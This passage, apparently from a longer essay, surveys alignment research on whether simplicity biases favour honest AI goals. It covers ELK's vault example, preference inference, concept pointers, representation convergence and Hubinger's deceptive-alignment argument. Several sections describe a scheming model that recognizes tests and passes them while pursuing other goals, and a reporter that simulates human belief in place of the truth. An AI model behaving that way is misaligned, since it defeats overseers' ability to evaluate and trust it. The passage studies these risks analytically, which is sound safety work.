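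These arguments are deliberately about the worst case. Christiano and colleagues reject a training method if they can describe any plausible situation in which it fails. According to *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the problem is hardest when the human way of understanding the world is simpler than the predictor's and translating between them is very complex. Christiano and colleagues think it possible that language models mostly use the same concepts as people. If so, the direct translator could well be simpler. Their argument therefore shows that simplicity can't guarantee honesty, but not that simplicity usually works against it.

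### Preferences and mistakes

The vault problem is worst when an AI represents the world very differently from people. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, reach a pessimistic conclusion without assuming that difference. Their learner is given a complete description of how a person would act in every situation and has to infer what the person wants. To do this, it has to divide the behaviour into a *reward function*, which specifies what the person values, and a *planner*, which turns those values into actions and includes the person's biases.

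Suppose someone who wants to lose weight eats cake every evening. At least five explanations fit everything this person does:

| What the person wants | How the person chooses |
|---|---|
| To lose weight and enjoy food | Fairly well, but with too much weight on immediate pleasure |
| The exact opposite | The exact opposite way, so that the two reversals cancel out |
| Nothing | By fixed habit, whatever the reward |
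| To do exactly what they do at each moment | Perfectly |
| To avoid doing what they do at each moment | As badly as possible |

Observing the person further could not distinguish between these explanations, because they predict the same actions in every situation. Preferring short programs doesn't help either. Any explanation has to contain enough information to generate the behaviour, and the last three add almost nothing to that minimum. The second is about as long as the first, since it only adds two minus signs.

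The first explanation, the one most people would give, is probably longer than the last three because it has to specify every bias and its strength. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment in which an irrelevant number affected how much people would pay for goods, more so for chocolate than for wine. The claim that the first explanation is longer is a conjecture with informal support, while the claims about the other four follow from simple proofs, provided the programming language is reasonable.

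Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people constantly judge one another's mistakes and often agree. They conclude that people must share assumptions about what is reasonable, and that these assumptions go beyond simplicity and don't come from observation. Developers could supply such assumptions, for instance by labelling some actions as mistakes, so the result doesn't rule out an AI learning what people want. But it gives strong reason to doubt that an AI would find people's preferences by looking for the simplest explanation of their behaviour, even if the AI and people agreed perfectly about what is simple.

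### Concepts that a model already has

The main optimistic argument is that human values could be easy to specify for a model that has already learned about people. Explaining honesty to a machine that knew nothing would take an enormous amount of text. But a language model has to predict what people write about honesty, kindness and broken promises, so it plausibly represents these ideas before anyone trains it to behave well. Specifying the intended goal then requires only a pointer to them. Carlsmith's estimates were meant to test an argument for scheming, but they also support this one. If the number of weights needed to point to different goals varies by at most a few dozen, the complexity of human values is no great obstacle. The training examples also constantly involve helpfulness and honesty, which may make those concepts easier to turn into goals.

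This is the modified hopeful argument from the discussion of pretraining. It holds that the model has already learned most of the complexity of human values, which addresses the usual objection that those values are complicated.

A model's pointer to its goal could pick out the wrong thing. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* compares the model to a duckling that treats the first thing it sees as its mother. This works for most ducklings, but not for one raised by people. A model could similarly point to what people want, to what they say they want, or to what the head of the company says. These agree in most training cases, and Hubinger expects that getting the pointer exactly right would take many small corrections. The networks trained on bird photographs are a warning, since they had learned to recognize the birds but still relied on the background.

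Belrose and Pope think this worry requires too much precision. They discuss the philosopher Jerry Fodor's question of whether a frog that snaps at flies is aiming at flies or at small black dots, and argue that no hidden fact settles it. Evolution only had to produce frogs that catch their food, and training only has to produce systems that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet. This is a good answer when those situations resemble the ones in training. But how the frog responds to moving dots in a room without flies is a question about behaviour, whatever one thinks about its goals, and so is what a network does with a blue triangle.

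### Whether representations converge

The argument about pointers would be stronger if capable learners tended to arrive at the same concepts. The alignment researcher John Wentworth has argued for a version of this idea, the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, which holds that the world makes some concepts useful to almost any learner. "Tree" might be one, because knowing that something is a tree helps to predict much else about it. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues connect this view with evidence that similar computational structures appear in networks of different sizes, which suggests that those structures may reflect the world and not just one model.

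In 2024, Minyoung Huh and others proposed a similar idea, the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, that networks' internal representations become more alike as the networks become larger and more capable, even when one learns from images and another from text. They suggested that this happens because all the networks are modelling the same reality. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) derives from this the prediction that the factors that make models converge should also make them more similar to human brains. *The Platonic Brain* (2026) examines whether better models trained on electrical recordings of brain activity become more like each other and more like models of images and language.

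The original study used 1,024 pictures with captions. For each picture, one can list the *k* pictures that an image model represents most similarly and the *k* captions that a language model represents most similarly to that picture's caption, then count the items on both lists. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) found in *Back into Plato's Cave* that this count captures only coarse structure. If *k* is 10, a match among 1,024 items has to be in roughly the closest 1%, which a picture of a terrier could achieve by being near other animals. Among a million items, it has to be in the closest 0.001%. Koepke and colleagues found that agreement collapses as the collection grows unless *k* grows in proportion, and that stronger language models and more detailed captions didn't produce fine-grained agreement.

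Other researchers disagree about what converges. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) prompted the view that capable models come to agree about which items are close neighbours. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) objects that the comparisons behind this view varied both the scale of the structure and the type of test (relationships between items or exact distances) at the same time. *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (2026) notes that earlier results were averages over many images, and shows that choosing particular images can raise or lower the agreement between vision and language models.

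Coarse agreement helps with simple concepts, since a model that groups animals with animals and vehicles with vehicles probably doesn't need a very long translation for either word. But fine distinctions matter most for honesty. "The diamond is there" and "a person would believe the diamond is there" are nearly always true or false together, so two models could agree on the broad layout of their concepts and still differ on this distinction. Agreement among networks also doesn't imply agreement with people, because separately trained networks pick up many of the same faint image patterns that people hardly notice.

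### What rich data can rule out

Developers don't have to rely on simplicity alone, because they can add examples on which a bad simple rule fails. In the coin experiment, placing the coin at random in a few percent of the training levels was enough to get the agent to pursue it. The agent learned the intended rule even though endless odd rules also fitted the new training levels. A preference for simplicity helps because, once the data exclude "go right", the next simplest rule is quite likely to be "get the coin".

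AI assistants are trained on far more varied situations than a video game offers. Each new kind of request may expose a rule that only resembles the intended one, so the most obvious shortcuts should fail early. Belrose and Pope also cite research by John Miller and others, who found that performance on the training task predicts performance on new data well across many tasks, even when the new data look fairly different. The formula used by Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also implies that training will favour the intended behaviour once there is enough data, provided that the data actually favour it.

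Hubinger accepts much of this. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* assumes training so varied that any successful model must fully understand what people want. Hubinger argues that a scheming model would understand this too and would pass every test for as long as passing was useful, so more examples of the same kind could not distinguish it from an aligned model. The objection is logically sound, but it matters only if training produces a schemer, and varied data might exclude the simpler mistakes before a model is capable enough to scheme.

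A second limit, which applies even without scheming, is that people can add examples only where they know the right answer. In the vault, separating the direct translator from the human simulator would take examples in which the video fools everyone, including the people who write the labels. Christiano and colleagues suggest starting with a weaker AI whose attempts at tampering are obvious, and hoping that the reporter generalizes from those cases to subtler ones. Whether it does again depends on which rule is simpler for the network.

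### From image cues to goals

The comparison with vision holds best where an AI's possible goals are like colour and shape, in that several fit the same training data, the network's biases determine which one it learns, and a few well-chosen examples can change the result. An AI could also plausibly represent what people want without acting on it, as networks did with the birds. None of this requires the AI to plan or to know that it is in training.

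The comparison is weaker on which goal is simpler. Scimeca and colleagues could estimate how many weights a network needed for each image cue, but no one has made a similar measurement for honesty and the goals a model might learn instead. The order of difficulty also might not carry over, because those networks had to extract colour and shape from pixels, whereas a language model can build a goal out of concepts it already has. The ease of extracting colour from pixels doesn't show whether "what people want" is harder to specify than "what people say".

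Scheming has no counterpart in the image experiments. A network that sorts by colour does so whether or not it is being tested, so a single blue triangle can expose it. A schemer would recognize the test and give the expected answer. The image experiments are therefore poor evidence for or against scheming, but reasonable evidence that a model can learn an unintended rule without scheming.

Honesty is also harder to label than shape. Anyone can see that a blue triangle is a triangle, so the makers of the shape game can label one once they think of it. But when an AI knows something that people have no way to check, people can think of the right question and still be unable to label the answer.
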